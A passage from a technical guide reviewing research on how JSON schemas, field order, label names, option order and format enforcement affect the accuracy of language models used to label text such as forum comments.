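```json
{
  "insult": true,
  "threat": false,
  "demeans_group": false,
  "label": "toxic"
}
```

Putting all the labels in one JSON object takes one request instead of four, but each field then depends on the ones above it. After writing `"insult": true`, the model is more likely to choose "toxic" as the overall label. This is useful if the overall label is supposed to follow from the parts, but it is a problem if the researcher wants to measure how often threats and insults occur together, because one answer may have influenced the other.

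*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* measured such effects using a description of one new business. Four models scored the business from 0 to 100 on ten criteria, including its team, finances and market. The researchers asked about each criterion in a separate prompt, then about all ten in one JSON schema, and then about all ten in a different order. They drew 30 sets of scores for each condition. They used Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that both sets of scores are equally spread out, to check whether a criterion's average had changed. They measured how far the scores had shifted with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of points that scores would have to move to turn one set into the other.

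The table counts the criteria whose average changed at the usual 5% significance level, and gives the mean distance over all ten criteria.

| Model | Separate or joint: criteria changed | Mean distance | New order: criteria changed | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8 of 10 | 4.3 points | 5 of 10 | 1.8 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 9 of 10 | 5.0 points | 4 of 10 | 2.2 points |
| GPT-4o | 9 of 10 | 6.4 points | 10 of 10 | 6.8 points |
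| GPT-4o mini | 5 of 10 | 3.5 points | 10 of 10 | 6.9 points |

Reordering the schema produced statistically significant changes in 29 of the 40 average scores, compared with about two expected by chance. The effect was smaller for the GPT-5 models but still present. GPT-5's score for finances changed by 4.5 points (p < 0.001), while its score for the structure of the description changed by 0.6 (p = 0.887). The largest change was 12.3 points, in GPT-4o mini's score for the team.

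These tests show that the shifts are not just random variation between draws. But the tests used only one description, so the shifts may be larger or smaller for other texts. Without expert scores, the tests also can't show which order was more accurate.

An earlier question can improve a later answer. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), GPT-6 Luna rated explanations of why a request had been denied. One prompt asked whether the stated reasons were true, whether acting on the explanation would get the request approved, and how good the explanation was overall. The researchers measured the ratings by AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of good cases from bad ones. Luna's overall quality rating reached 0.94 in this joint prompt and 0.89 when that was the only question. The rating for whether the advice would work hardly changed (0.96 and 0.97). Answering the concrete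 question about the advice first seems to have helped the model answer the vaguer question of overall quality.

For the forum comments, it therefore makes sense to put the specific questions before the overall label. If the criteria have to be judged independently, separate requests are safer, but they take four times as many calls in this example. If that is too expensive, *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* suggests randomising the order of the criteria. The fields still influence one another, but a single order no longer biases every item in the same way.

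### Yes or no, a scale, or a probability

The answer format can reverse a result. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, three models judged the statement that one business model was better than another. They answered 20 times each with yes or no, on a five-point scale of agreement, and with a probability from 0 to 100. GPT-4o mini almost always answered "No" in the yes-or-no version, but leaned towards agreement in the other two. The smaller reasoning model o4-mini was fairly consistent. A researcher who asks for a toxicity score and treats everything above 50 as toxic may get different labels from one who asks for "toxic" or "not toxic" directly.

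The number of categories also affects accuracy. When Wang and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on film and business reviews, its accuracy was 25 percentage points higher with three levels of sentiment than with five, and 44 points higher with two. Much of this gain was inevitable, since guessing is right 20% of the time with five equally common categories and 50% with two. Confusing "negative" with "very negative" also stops being an error once the two are merged, and the two-level version left out neutral reviews. The study did not test whether asking for fewer levels is better than collecting five and merging them afterwards.

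### Numbers, letters and words

The same five levels can appear in an enum as numbers, letters or words. Wang and colleagues tested whether reversing a numeric scale changed the labels models gave. One version of the prompt defined 1 as "very negative" and 5 as "very positive", and the other swapped the direction. They also reversed the labels of the 25 examples in the prompt, then converted the answers back to a common scale. On 200 film reviews at temperature zero, the share of labels that changed ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 19.5% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick.

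Some of these changes might occur on any second run, so the researchers also ran the models at temperature 0.7 and repeated the original prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed none of its labels when the prompt stayed the same, but 10.5% when the scale was reversed. For six of the ten models, reversing the scale changed significantly more labels than repeating the prompt. For the other four, any effect was too small to distinguish from random variation.

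The test combines two effects, because reversing the scale changes the order in which the prompt lists the categories and also goes against the common habit of giving higher numbers to better reviews. A scale that follows the usual habit avoids the second problem, so a higher toxicity score should mean a more toxic comment.

Wang and colleagues then compared types of label with Qwen3-8B on five datasets. With numeric labels, the model's accuracy was 55.6%, and reversing the scale changed 12.7% of labels. The table shows how far the other types differed from those figures, in percentage points.

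| Labels | Accuracy | Labels changed by reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Letters, such as A to E | +2.2 | +3.3 |
| Codes, such as Option_1 to Option_5 | +6.5 | +0.5 |
| Words, such as "very negative" | +1.3 | +59.5 |

One-letter codes did better than numbers, for unclear reasons, but the difference varied by more than its own size between datasets and runs, so the two did about equally well. This is mildly reassuring for researchers who use one-letter codes to avoid the distortions that masking causes.

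The figure for words implies that about 72% of the labels changed, but it is not a good reason to avoid words, because the changes may come from how the answers were converted. The paper's rule for converting reversed answers is written for numbered positions, so 2 becomes 4 on a five-point scale. A word keeps its meaning wherever it appears in the list. If the researchers applied the same rule to words, a model that answered "positive" both times would have counted as switching to "negative". The paper does not describe a separate rule for words.

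The thinking version of Qwen3-8B was 3 points more accurate than the ordinary version, but reversing the scale changed more of its labels, by 9.4 points. Reasoning therefore does not necessarily make a model less sensitive to how a scale is laid out.

Anthropic's service does not guarantee the capitalisation of enum values, so a script should ignore case when it compares labels. The service also does not enforce numerical limits. Anthropic's software moves them into the field's description and may check them only after the model has answered, so a short numerical scale is safer as an enum.

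### Label names and their definitions

A label name already has a meaning for the model before the researcher defines it. That meaning usually agrees with the researcher's definition, so a correct label does not show which one the model used. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by attaching each definition to the wrong label. For example, if the definition of a rally appeared under the name "march", a model that followed the definitions would label a report of a rally "march".

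The researchers used three collections of political texts that people had already labelled, and rearranged the definitions in ten different ways. The small open model Mistral-7B labelled 1,000 texts from each collection, with these results:

| Texts | Categories | Followed the definition | Kept the original label | Other label | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protest reports | 8 | 10.8% | 55.8% | 32.4% | 1.1% |
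| Political violence in Pakistan | 12 | 12.9% | 20.9% | 65.3% | 0.9% |
| Party platforms | 49 | 3.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% | 8.6% |

Mistral kept the original label far more often than it followed the new definition, except in the reports from Pakistan, where most answers matched neither. Training Mistral and a small Llama model on human-labelled texts raised the share of original labels by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points, with little or no gain in following the definitions.

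This is a harsh test, since no researcher would define a rally as a march on purpose, and larger models may follow unusual definitions better. Correct definitions can still help. Mishra and colleagues also compared prompts that contained only the label names with prompts that contained the correct definitions. They scored the labels by weighted F1, which combines precision and recall across the categories and reaches 1 for perfect labels. On the reports from Pakistan, definitions raised Mistral's score from 0.449 to 0.548 and that of the much larger Llama 3.3 70B from 0.591 to 0.704. On the party platforms, Mistral gained 0.010 and Llama 0.042, and on the US protests both models did very slightly worse with definitions.

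The categories for Pakistan depend partly on who attacked whom, which a name like "terrorism" doesn't specify. Names like "rally" and "march" may contain most of the information the model needs.

Labelling is most at risk of error when a category's definition departs from everyday usage. Suppose a researcher counts a comment as toxic only if it attacks a group. A model may still label a comment that attacks no group "toxic", because the word usually has a broader meaning. Calling the category "attack on a group" removes the conflict. Examples in the prompt also have to follow the new definition. When Mishra and colleagues changed the labels of the examples to match the rearranged definitions, the models followed those definitions much more often.

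### The order of the options

The order of the options can affect even a model that writes no fields. In *Maya a1*, Khan and Logesh L (2026) tested Laya, which, like Jev, chooses from a list without generating text. It reads the question and all the options in one pass and gives each option a score. The researchers gave it 951 questions with 3 to 12 options each and listed the options in several orders. Laya changed its answer to 25.8% of the questions, and to 19.7% of those in English.

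Most of the changes affected answers that were already uncertain. Among the third of questions on which Laya was least confident, 54% of answers changed, compared with 8% in the most confident third. Voting over all the orders took about four times the computation and raised accuracy only from 69.1% to 69.7%. Trying a second order is therefore more useful for finding doubtful items than for correcting them.

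Khan and Logesh L reduced the effect of option order by training the model further. After training on extra questions with the options in a fixed order, the model still changed 11.4% of its answers when the options were reordered, compared with 7.2% after training on the same questions with shuffled options. Changing the layout so that all the options shared the same positions in the input reduced this to 0.5%. Another language model had written and checked the questions, so the accuracy figures measure agreement with that model, but the share of changed answers does not depend on which labels were correct.

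Researchers who use a general-purpose model usually can't retrain it or change its architecture, but they can vary the order of the options. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* swapped two business models in the prompt and found some sensitivity to their order in GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o4-mini.

The order of the labels in an enum can affect the model's choice only if the schema appears in the prompt, where the model processes "toxic", "not toxic" and "unclear" in that order, like any other list. If an engine uses the schema only to mask tokens, the order has no effect, because the set of permitted tokens stays the same. None of these experiments varied the order of an enum directly.

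### Field names and descriptions

Field names and descriptions can also reach the model as text. When a developer enforces a schema, Anthropic automatically adds a system prompt that explains the expected format to Claude. A field called "reason" asks for an argument, while "evidence_of_toxicity" implies that such evidence exists. For the comment about the map, that name could sway the model toward a toxic label before it reaches the label field.

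A description can say more precisely what belongs in a field:

```json
"reason": {
  "type": "string",
  "description": "Quote the words that matter most, then say whether they fit the definition."
}
```

The decoder enforces only that the value is a string. The description works like any other instruction, and the model may not follow it.

For *From Prompts to Templates*, Mao, He and Chen (2025) collected 2,163 prompt templates from open-source software. Among those that asked for JSON, 36% did not name the fields, 20% only named them, and 44% named and described them. They then rewrote five templates in all three styles and ran each with three inputs. Two people rated the output from 1 to 5 for its format and for how well the content matched the request.

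| Template | Format: Llama 3 70B | Format: GPT-4o | Content: Llama 3 70B | Content: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON only | 3.09 | 3.21 | 3.70 | 3.50 |
| With field names | 4.66 | 4.86 | 4.02 | 4.30 |
| With names and descriptions | 4.90 | 4.96 | 4.47 | 4.53 |

Field names accounted for most of the improvement in format, while descriptions also improved the content. In one example, the field name "username" was unclear until a description defined it as the Twitter handle starting with "@". A field called "label" is just as vague without a description or a list of permitted values.

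The test was small, with 15 filled-in templates per style, and its tasks included analysing tweets and parsing internet records. The ratings measured how well the output followed the request, not how accurate the labels were against a gold standard. Even less evidence exists on how the choice of field name affects the labels. Tam and colleagues varied the names in their templates, using "reasoning" in some and "step-by-step reasoning" in others, but they also changed other wording and reported averages over all the versions. How much a name like "evidence_of_toxicity" would shift the labels is therefore unknown.

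## Accuracy with and without JSON, by kind of task

A researcher could drop the template instead of tuning its field names and option order, let the model answer in prose, and extract the label afterwards. Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether this gives more accurate answers. In most of their experiments, JSON reduced accuracy most when a model had to work out its answer in several steps, and little when it only had to choose a category. There is less evidence about choosing a category than people on either side tend to assume.

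### Seven tasks in prose and in JSON

The argument began with *Let Me Speak Freely?*, in which Tam and colleagues gave five models three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks. The reasoning tasks were:

- GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems
- Last Letter, which asks for the last letters of several words joined together
- Shuffled Objects, in which the model follows a series of swaps and picks the final state from a lettered list

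The classification tasks are closer to labelling:

- DDXPlus, which asks for a patient's diagnosis from a list of 49 diseases
- MultiFin, which sorts financial texts by topic
- Sports Understanding, which asks whether a made-up sentence about sport is plausible
- Task 280, which asks whether a stereotype concerns gender, profession, race or religion

The models answered in prose, in JSON requested only in the prompt, in JSON mode, or in prose that a second call converted to JSON. The JSON templates were simple, usually with one field for the reasoning and one for the answer. Because small changes in wording can affect a model's answers, the researchers wrote three versions of each task description and three of each format instruction, and averaged the results over the nine combinations. Claude 3 Haiku extracted the final result from each prose answer.

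The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the reasoning tasks, first in prose and then in prompted JSON.

| Model | Last Letter | GSM8K | Shuffled Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65.4 → 77.0 | 89.3 → 89.2 | 58.2 → 65.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.7 → 25.2 | 76.6 → 49.3 | 20.4 → 20.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 57.7 → 56.7 | 86.5 → 23.4 | 36.6 → 49.3 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 70.1 → 28.0 | 74.7 → 48.9 | 27.0 → 15.7 |
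| Gemma 2 9B | 56.8 → 39.0 | 86.5 → 84.2 | 49.4 → 50.5 |

Six of the fifteen scores fell by more than 15 percentage points. But Gemini scored higher with JSON on two of the three tasks, and Claude gained almost 13 points on Shuffled Objects.

One of the maths problems shows how JSON can interfere. Eliza works 45 hours, earning $10 an hour for the first 40 and 1.2 times as much for overtime. In prose, GPT-3.5 calculated $400 for the regular hours and $60 for the overtime, and correctly answered 460. In JSON, it described the steps in the reasoning field ("Calculate the earnings for the first 40 hours" and so on) but did none of the arithmetic, and answered 490.

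JSON mode gave the worst results on Last Letter, where Gemini scored 0.7%, GPT-3.5 1.8% and LLaMA 7.6%. At least in GPT-3.5's case, the answer came before the reasoning every time. On GSM8K, however, LLaMA was more accurate with the stricter format, scoring 65.4% in JSON mode and 48.9% in prompted JSON.

Tam and colleagues also tried a looser instruction on GSM8K that asked for JSON without specifying fields. Accuracy rose from 23.4% to 87.0% for Claude, from 49.3% to 74.7% for GPT-3.5 and from 48.9% to 64.7% for LLaMA. Claude and GPT-3.5 were then about as accurate as when they answered in prose. This isn't a practical solution for labelling, because a script has to read the label from a known field, but it suggests that the particular templates caused much of the loss.

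### The classification results

JSON often did better than prose on the classification tasks. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers in prose, prompted JSON and JSON mode. The paper has JSON-mode scores for three of the models.

| Model | DDXPlus | Sports Understanding | Task 280 | MultiFin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41.6 / 60.3 / 84.9 | 79.9 / 78.9 / 77.8 | 68.6 / 70.3 / 67.2 | 63.5 / 65.2 / 66.8 |
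| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.1 / 55.5 / 51.9 | 67.2 / 80.0 / 76.8 | 72.7 / 70.6 / 78.1 | 63.0 / 64.0 / 66.0 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 12.0 / 23.4 / 22.6 | 69.5 / 73.4 / 72.1 | 65.3 / 39.5 / 74.6 | 60.3 / 57.7 / 54.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33.8 / 52.0 / – | 77.8 / 78.7 / – | 61.1 / 49.5 / – | 62.0 / 63.7 / – |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22.9 / 53.0 / – | 76.1 / 72.7 / – | 69.8 / 65.6 / – | 70.0 / 70.2 / – |

JSON mode was more accurate than prose in nine of the twelve comparisons. Most of the large gains came from DDXPlus, where Gemini's accuracy doubled. On the other three tasks, JSON mode averaged 2.7 points higher than prose, and prompted JSON averaged 1.8 points lower.

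Task 280 accounts for that small average loss. LLaMA's accuracy there fell from 65.3% in prose to 39.5% in prompted JSON but rose to 74.6% in JSON mode, so the model could do the task in JSON. Its prompted JSON score also depended heavily on the wording. The standard deviation across the nine prompts was 22.4 points, compared with 2.0 in JSON mode, so a result from only one prompt could have been misleading.

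Tam and colleagues suggest that JSON mode helps with classification by limiting the possible answers, while prose lets the model stray and makes its answer harder to extract. They argue that a rigid format hinders the intermediate steps in reasoning tasks.

The idea that models write out less of their working in JSON fits the evidence fairly well. GPT-3.5's output costs, which depend on the length of its answers, were about a quarter lower in JSON than in prose on both GSM8K and DDXPlus. Accuracy fell by 27 points on the maths problems in GSM8K and rose by 11 on the diagnoses in DDXPlus. Writing less seems to lower accuracy mainly when the answer depends on intermediate steps.

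The part of the explanation about limiting the answers is harder to accept. JSON mode does not limit a field to permitted labels, and prompted JSON, which enforces nothing, raised accuracy on DDXPlus by 11 to 30 points for all five models. Shuffled Objects also has a short list of possible answers, like the classification tasks, but JSON later turned out to do the most harm on that task.

Another possible explanation for DDXPlus is that the prose scores understated the models' accuracy. A model that discusses three possible diagnoses in prose may not end with one of the 49 names, and Claude 3 Haiku then had to decide which one the model meant. Nobody checked the extracted diagnoses by hand, and the researchers checked this kind of extraction against human readers only indirectly. People's readings of 300 reasoning answers agreed with GPT-4 Turbo's on 97.7%, and Claude's readings of a larger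 set, which included classification answers, agreed with GPT-4 Turbo's at a Cohen's kappa of 0.86.

### How much of the gap was parsing?

JSON can also look less accurate if the program reading the answers fails to parse some of them. Tam and colleagues counted the unreadable answers and concluded that they were not the main cause of the lower accuracy. On Last Letter, only 0.15% of LLaMA's JSON answers were unreadable, but its accuracy was 42 points lower than in prose. On GSM8K, 0.13% of GPT-3.5's JSON answers were unreadable and its accuracy was 27 points lower, so parsing failures can't explain either gap.

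Parsing failures explain most of Claude's drop in accuracy on GSM8K, the largest drop from prose to prompted JSON. The parser failed on 60% of Claude's JSON answers. When the researchers had Claude reformat them, accuracy rose from 23.4% to about 68%, so formatting accounted for roughly 45 of the 63 points lost. The same repair recovered 14.5 of the 26 points LLaMA had lost. Much of the apparent decline in reasoning in the first table is therefore low coverage, which reformatting can fix.

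Nearly all the JSON was readable on the classification tasks. The main exception was again Claude, which gave unreadable answers 10% of the time on Task 280. These probably account for about half of its 12-point loss in accuracy there.

### The reply from dottxt

The best-known reply came from dottxt, a company that sells software for structured generation and so had an obvious interest in the outcome. Will Kurt, in *Say What You Mean* (2024), repeated the three reasoning tasks with LLaMA 3 8B and got higher accuracy with an enforced structure on all of them:

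| Task | Not enforced | Enforced |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77% | 78% |
| Last Letter | 73% | 77% |
| Shuffled Objects | 41% | 44% |

Kurt's strongest criticism is about the prompts. For Last Letter in JSON mode, a recorded prompt told LLaMA only that it "must use the tool", without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or describing the fields. The prose prompt specified the answer format, so it is unsurprising that the model did badly with the JSON-mode prompt. Kurt wrote a new prompt that described both fields and included a worked example. Kurt also enforced a schema that limited the reasoning to 250 characters and the answer to four capital letters.

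The other main criticism is that Tam and colleagues used a second model to read the prose answers. In one recorded run on Last Letter, a strict search for the phrase "answer is" followed by four letters found the right answer only 35% of the time, because LLaMA often wrote the letters in other forms, such as "e-S-S-E". When Claude read the answers instead, accuracy was 57%. Kurt then added a few search rules for these variants and got 61%.

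This criticism strengthens the case for JSON if a project has only a strict parser, because such a project would get far fewer correct answers from prose than the paper suggests. But a careful parser got more correct answers from the prose than Claude did, so using it instead would have widened the gap that Kurt was trying to explain away.

Kurt's results are also narrower than the title suggests. In the final Last Letter comparison, both versions used the same prompt asking for JSON, but only one enforced the format. Enforcement did not lower accuracy there, which fits the theorem of Nguyen and colleagues. The comparison does not test whether asking for JSON lowers accuracy relative to asking for prose. Kurt did get 68% with an enforced prose format and 77% with enforced JSON, but the two prompts also differed in other ways. The gain from enforcement, from 73% to 77% on 150 questions, is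 six more correct answers and could easily be chance.

### Castillo's rerun

Dylan Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, found the reply convincing but wondered whether it would hold for other models. He first reran the LLaMA experiment with fairer prompts, in which the unstructured version asked for ordinary prose with the answer on a final line. Accuracy was again close, at 80.0% in prose and 79.5% in enforced JSON on GSM8K, 74.0% and 78.0% on Last Letter, and 42.7% and 43.9% on Shuffled Objects.

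The results for GPT-4o mini were different. Castillo tested it with no examples in the prompt and with three, and compared prose with three ways of getting JSON from OpenAI's service. In the first, function calling, the model fills in the arguments of a function. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Examples | Prose | Function calling | JSON mode | Enforced schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
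| GSM8K | none | 94.3 | 92.1 | 93.3 | 93.5 |
| GSM8K | three | 93.9 | 92.7 | 93.3 | 93.0 |
| Last Letter | none | 87.3 | 88.0 | 90.0 | 87.3 |
| Last Letter | three | 92.0 | 94.7 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| Shuffled Objects | none | 95.1 | 79.7 | 81.7 | 89.8 |
| Shuffled Objects | three | 92.7 | 69.5 | 62.6 | 65.9 |

Prose and JSON showed no clear difference in accuracy on GSM8K or Last Letter. On Shuffled Objects, prose was more accurate than every kind of JSON, by 5 to 30 points. Castillo had not expected this and could not close the gap by adjusting the prompts.

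Better prompts seem to have produced the gap between prose and JSON. When Tam and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on Shuffled Objects, it scored 82.9% in prose and 81.8% with an enforced schema. Castillo's prompts without examples raised both scores, but raised prose by more. Adding three examples then lowered the enforced-schema score by 24 points and the prose score by 2. It is unclear why. Kurt showed that bad prompts can make JSON look worse than it is. They can also hide a real difference.

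Castillo retried answers that could not be parsed up to three times, mainly because function calling often failed without examples. The parser for prose was also slightly more lenient. Neither choice could have produced a gap of this size on Shuffled Objects, where JSON mode and the enforced schema had no parsing errors.

Neither Kurt nor Castillo repeated the classification tasks, because both accepted that structured output does better on them. This agreement between opponents adds little evidence, since it rests on a single set of experiments, with the same unequal prompts and the same second model reading the answers. Those flaws worked against JSON on reasoning and could have favoured it on classification.

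### Matched prompts and significance tests

A later study, *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), used more comparable prompts. The researchers had GPT-4o answer eight tasks in prose, JSON, XML and YAML, and every version asked for both the reasoning and the answer. They also varied the system prompt to separate the effect of the format from that of the instructions.

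To test whether the format had an effect, the researchers looked at the questions that the model got right in one format and wrong in the other. If the format makes no difference, there should be about as many of these questions in each direction, and McNemar's test measures how far the counts depart from an even split. The researchers combined the results across system prompts, then tested separately whether changing the instructions had an effect.

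They found no causal effect of the format in 43 of 48 scenarios. These scenarios were only 24 combinations of task and format, each judged at two significance levels, 5% and 10%, so they provide less evidence than 48 separate tests would. The five scenarios with an effect come from three combinations: JSON on Shuffled Objects, and YAML on Last Letter and on a task about computer code. At the 5% level, two of the 24 combinations showed an effect, when about one would be expected by chance. At the 10% level, three did, when about two would be expected.

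JSON therefore made a detectable difference on only one task, again Shuffled Objects, where GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 96.5% (p = 0.030). GPT-4.1 had trouble with the same task, while format did not affect o3, a reasoning model, on any task. One significant result out of eight could be chance, but three studies have now found some model doing worse in JSON on this task, although other models did better in the original experiment.

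Two of the tasks, built on data about German loan applicants, look more like labelling. GPT-4o scored 69.3% in prose and 70.0% in JSON on the task that involves checking facts, and 48.4% in prose and 49.5% in JSON on the one that involves drawing financial inferences. Neither difference was statistically significant.

However, a non-significant result doesn't prove that the format is harmless. On a set of questions about running computer systems, accuracy rose from 25.0% in prose to 33.0% in JSON, and even that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.179). A loss of a few points on a task of that kind would have gone undetected, and it can matter a good deal when labelling ten thousand comments.

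Yuan and colleagues found that smaller models were more sensitive to format, which had an effect in 7 of 24 scenarios. On some tasks, fewer than half of these models' outputs were in the requested format. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) similarly reports substantial losses for open models but little or none for most recent closed ones. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) concludes that a structured prompt can be neutral for a strong model and severely harmful for a weaker one. The large losses in the 2024 experiments are therefore a poor guide to how leading models perform today, though they may still be relevant to someone running an 8-billion-parameter model on a laptop.

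A format can also affect choices that have no right answer. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) tested models on one-word choices, such as naming a tree. When the prompt asked for a data format instead of prose, the answers became slightly more predictable, with average surprisal (a measure of how unusual an answer is) falling from 1.80 to 1.58 bits. Individually, six of the 44 models changed significantly, all towards the most common answer. A template might also push the labels for borderline forum comments towards "not toxic", the most common label on most forums, but this is speculation, since naming a tree is very different from applying a definition.

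### Marking words and phrases

Some projects label parts of a text instead of the whole. In entity recognition, the model marks names of people, places or drugs. In slot filling, it picks out details such as the destination and date in a travel request. The output format matters much more for these tasks than for labelling whole texts, because the model has to both choose each label and report where it belongs.

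*Format Matters* (Lepagnol, Ghannay and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open models on four datasets for understanding spoken requests and three for entity recognition. The models answered in JSON, in XML or as name-value pairs within a line of text. Depending on the model and dataset, changing the format moved the F1 score by 2 to 46 points, and a 46-point change is larger than most differences between models. The best format also varied, so a general rule to use or avoid JSON would not be good advice for this kind of task.

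JSON sometimes scores higher than other output formats. *LLMs are Better Than You Think* (2025) compares three formats for recognising entities in NCBI, a biomedical dataset. GPT-4o mini scored 77.6 with JSON, 74.8 when it wrote a Python function, and 71.3 when it put tags in the text. GPT-4o's scores were closer together, at 82.7, 81.7 and 80.1 in the same order.

*Lost in Formatting* (Ravikumar, Ibrahim and Batista-Navarro, 2026) provides the most informative comparison, in which eight open models were trained separately for each of six formats. In the JSON format, the model lists each phrase it finds with its label. In the prose format, it does the same in short sentences, such as "'Paris' is an entity of type 'GPE'" (a place with a government). In the column format, it copies the whole text, one word per line, and labels every word, including those in no category. The table gives the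 F1 scores for these three formats, averaged over the eight models.

| Dataset | Words per text | Labelled phrases per text | JSON list | Prose list | Every word labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHEE (drug reports) | 22 | 1.0 | 69.0 | 68.6 | 65.6 |
| ACE2005 (news events) | 22 | 1.3 | 70.8 | 68.0 | 74.6 |
| OntoNotes (mixed texts) | 24 | 2.5 | 87.5 | 88.7 | 89.6 |
| NounAtlas (mixed texts) | 35 | 2.5 | 59.5 | 62.3 | 59.5 |
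| SpRL-2012 (spatial language) | 18 | 4.5 | 82.7 | 81.7 | 83.3 |
| BC5CDR (biomedical) | 188 | 19.2 | 69.5 | 66.7 | 88.1 |

On the long biomedical texts, labelling every word beat the JSON list by almost 19 points. Ravikumar and colleagues explain that a model can easily skip a phrase when it writes a list, but not when it has to label every word. Some of the models also repeated the same entity until they reached their length limit. On the drug reports, where each text had only one phrase to find, the list did slightly better.

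The prose list did about as badly as JSON on the biomedical texts, and worse than JSON on four of the six datasets. The loss of accuracy therefore came mostly from asking for a list, not from JSON's brackets and quotation marks. Someone who compared JSON only with word-by-word labels would probably have blamed JSON.

These trained models received only the text (plus one extra cue for NounAtlas) and no instructions, so the figures may not apply to a general-purpose model with a detailed prompt. The forum template asks for one label per comment, which makes it much closer to the drug reports than to the biomedical articles. But a template that asked for every insult in a long thread could well have the same problem.

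### Labelling tasks that need working

Some codebooks require reasoning similar to that used in joining the last letters of words. JSON might lower accuracy on these codebooks, but this is an inference from the reasoning tasks, since none of these experiments tested such codebooks directly.

Rules with exceptions are one example. Suppose an insult makes a comment toxic unless the writer is quoting someone else's insult to object to it, and this exception doesn't apply if the writer adds their own insult. The model has to find the insult, work out whose it is, and look for another. If the "reason" field contains only "Quotes an insult", the model has skipped the later steps, much as GPT-3.5 described Eliza's wages without calculating them.

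Counting carries the same risk. If three insults make a comment "severely toxic", a model that doesn't list them has to estimate the total. Comparing passages may be even harder, because the model has to keep track of who said what to decide whether a reply contradicts the writer's earlier post or which of five users a remark is aimed at. This is similar to Shuffled Objects, the task on which GPT-4o mini did worse in JSON even with good prompts.

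Using JSON is riskier for accuracy when a codebook is long because the model has to apply rules one after another than when it is long only because it has many categories. DDXPlus had 49 possible answers, and all five models did better on it in JSON, although the way answers were extracted from the prose responses may have exaggerated the gain.

Deciding whether "Well done, genius", the comment about the map, is an insult probably belongs with the simpler tasks. It is hard, but it takes only one judgement, and writing out more steps may not make it easier. As a rough test for other codebooks, a task belongs with the simpler ones if a trained human coder wouldn't want scratch paper for it.

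## Where the loss of accuracy arises, and how to avoid it

If a model is less accurate in JSON than in prose, there are two possible causes. Requesting a format in the prompt can change how the model works through the question, and masking tokens during decoding to enforce that format can change what the model writes. Turning off enforcement helps only if masking caused the loss. If the request caused it, turning off enforcement brings back parsing failures and leaves most of the loss.

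### The same prompt with and without a mask

Asking for JSON and enforcing it may each reduce accuracy, and three runs on the same items can separate their effects. The first run asks for ordinary prose, the second asks for JSON without enforcing it, and the third repeats the second prompt with enforcement on, so the decoder masks tokens that would break the format. Any change in accuracy between the first two runs comes from the request, and any change between the last two comes from the mask. An experiment that compares only prose with enforced JSON can't separate the two effects.

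Lee and colleagues made this comparison in *The Format Tax* for JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. They tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The reasoning tasks were 500 competition maths problems, 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and 500 logic puzzles. The templates had one field for the reasoning and one for the answer.

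A right answer counted even if its format was broken. On the maths problems, a program that searched the outputs for the answer put the average loss at 10.1 percentage points, but it missed many right answers inside the markup. When a language model compared the answers with the solutions instead, the average loss was 6.6 points.

On the open models, a prompt with both the schema and worked examples lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcement lowered it by a further 1.6. The researchers also tested each of the 72 combinations of model, task and format separately and found a statistically significant loss in 39. In 36 of those, the request alone was enough to cause a significant loss, and in the other three the loss appeared only under enforcement.

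Averaged over all versions of the prompt, the results for the open models were:

| | Valid format | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | – | 61.5% |
| Format requested | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Format enforced | 92.2% | 55.7% |

Enforcement made far more of the outputs valid without making more of the answers right.

The next table covers only JSON. It gives each model's average accuracy on the three reasoning tasks when it answers in prose, and the change in percentage points when it answers in JSON.

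| Model | Prose | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −6.8 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −8.3 | −12.1 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −2.0 | −2.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −5.3 | −9.1 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −5.9 | −7.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −2.2 | −3.1 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.9 | −3.3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +4.7 | +1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.5 | +1.6 |
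| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +1.9 | +4.3 |

Asking for JSON lowered the accuracy of the six open models by about 5 points, and the mask lowered it by about 2 more. The three newer closed models lost no accuracy on average. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok improved, mostly on the logic puzzles, where Lee and colleagues think the template led the models to work through the clues more reliably. Nobody outside the companies knows why the closed models do better with JSON, but they may have had more training on structured output.

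In one case, GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on the maths problems fell by 59 points with an enforced XML format. Instead of calculating, the model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." It did not do this in JSON, which is a good reason to stay with JSON if a provider's service has been built around it.

### Why the request changes the answer

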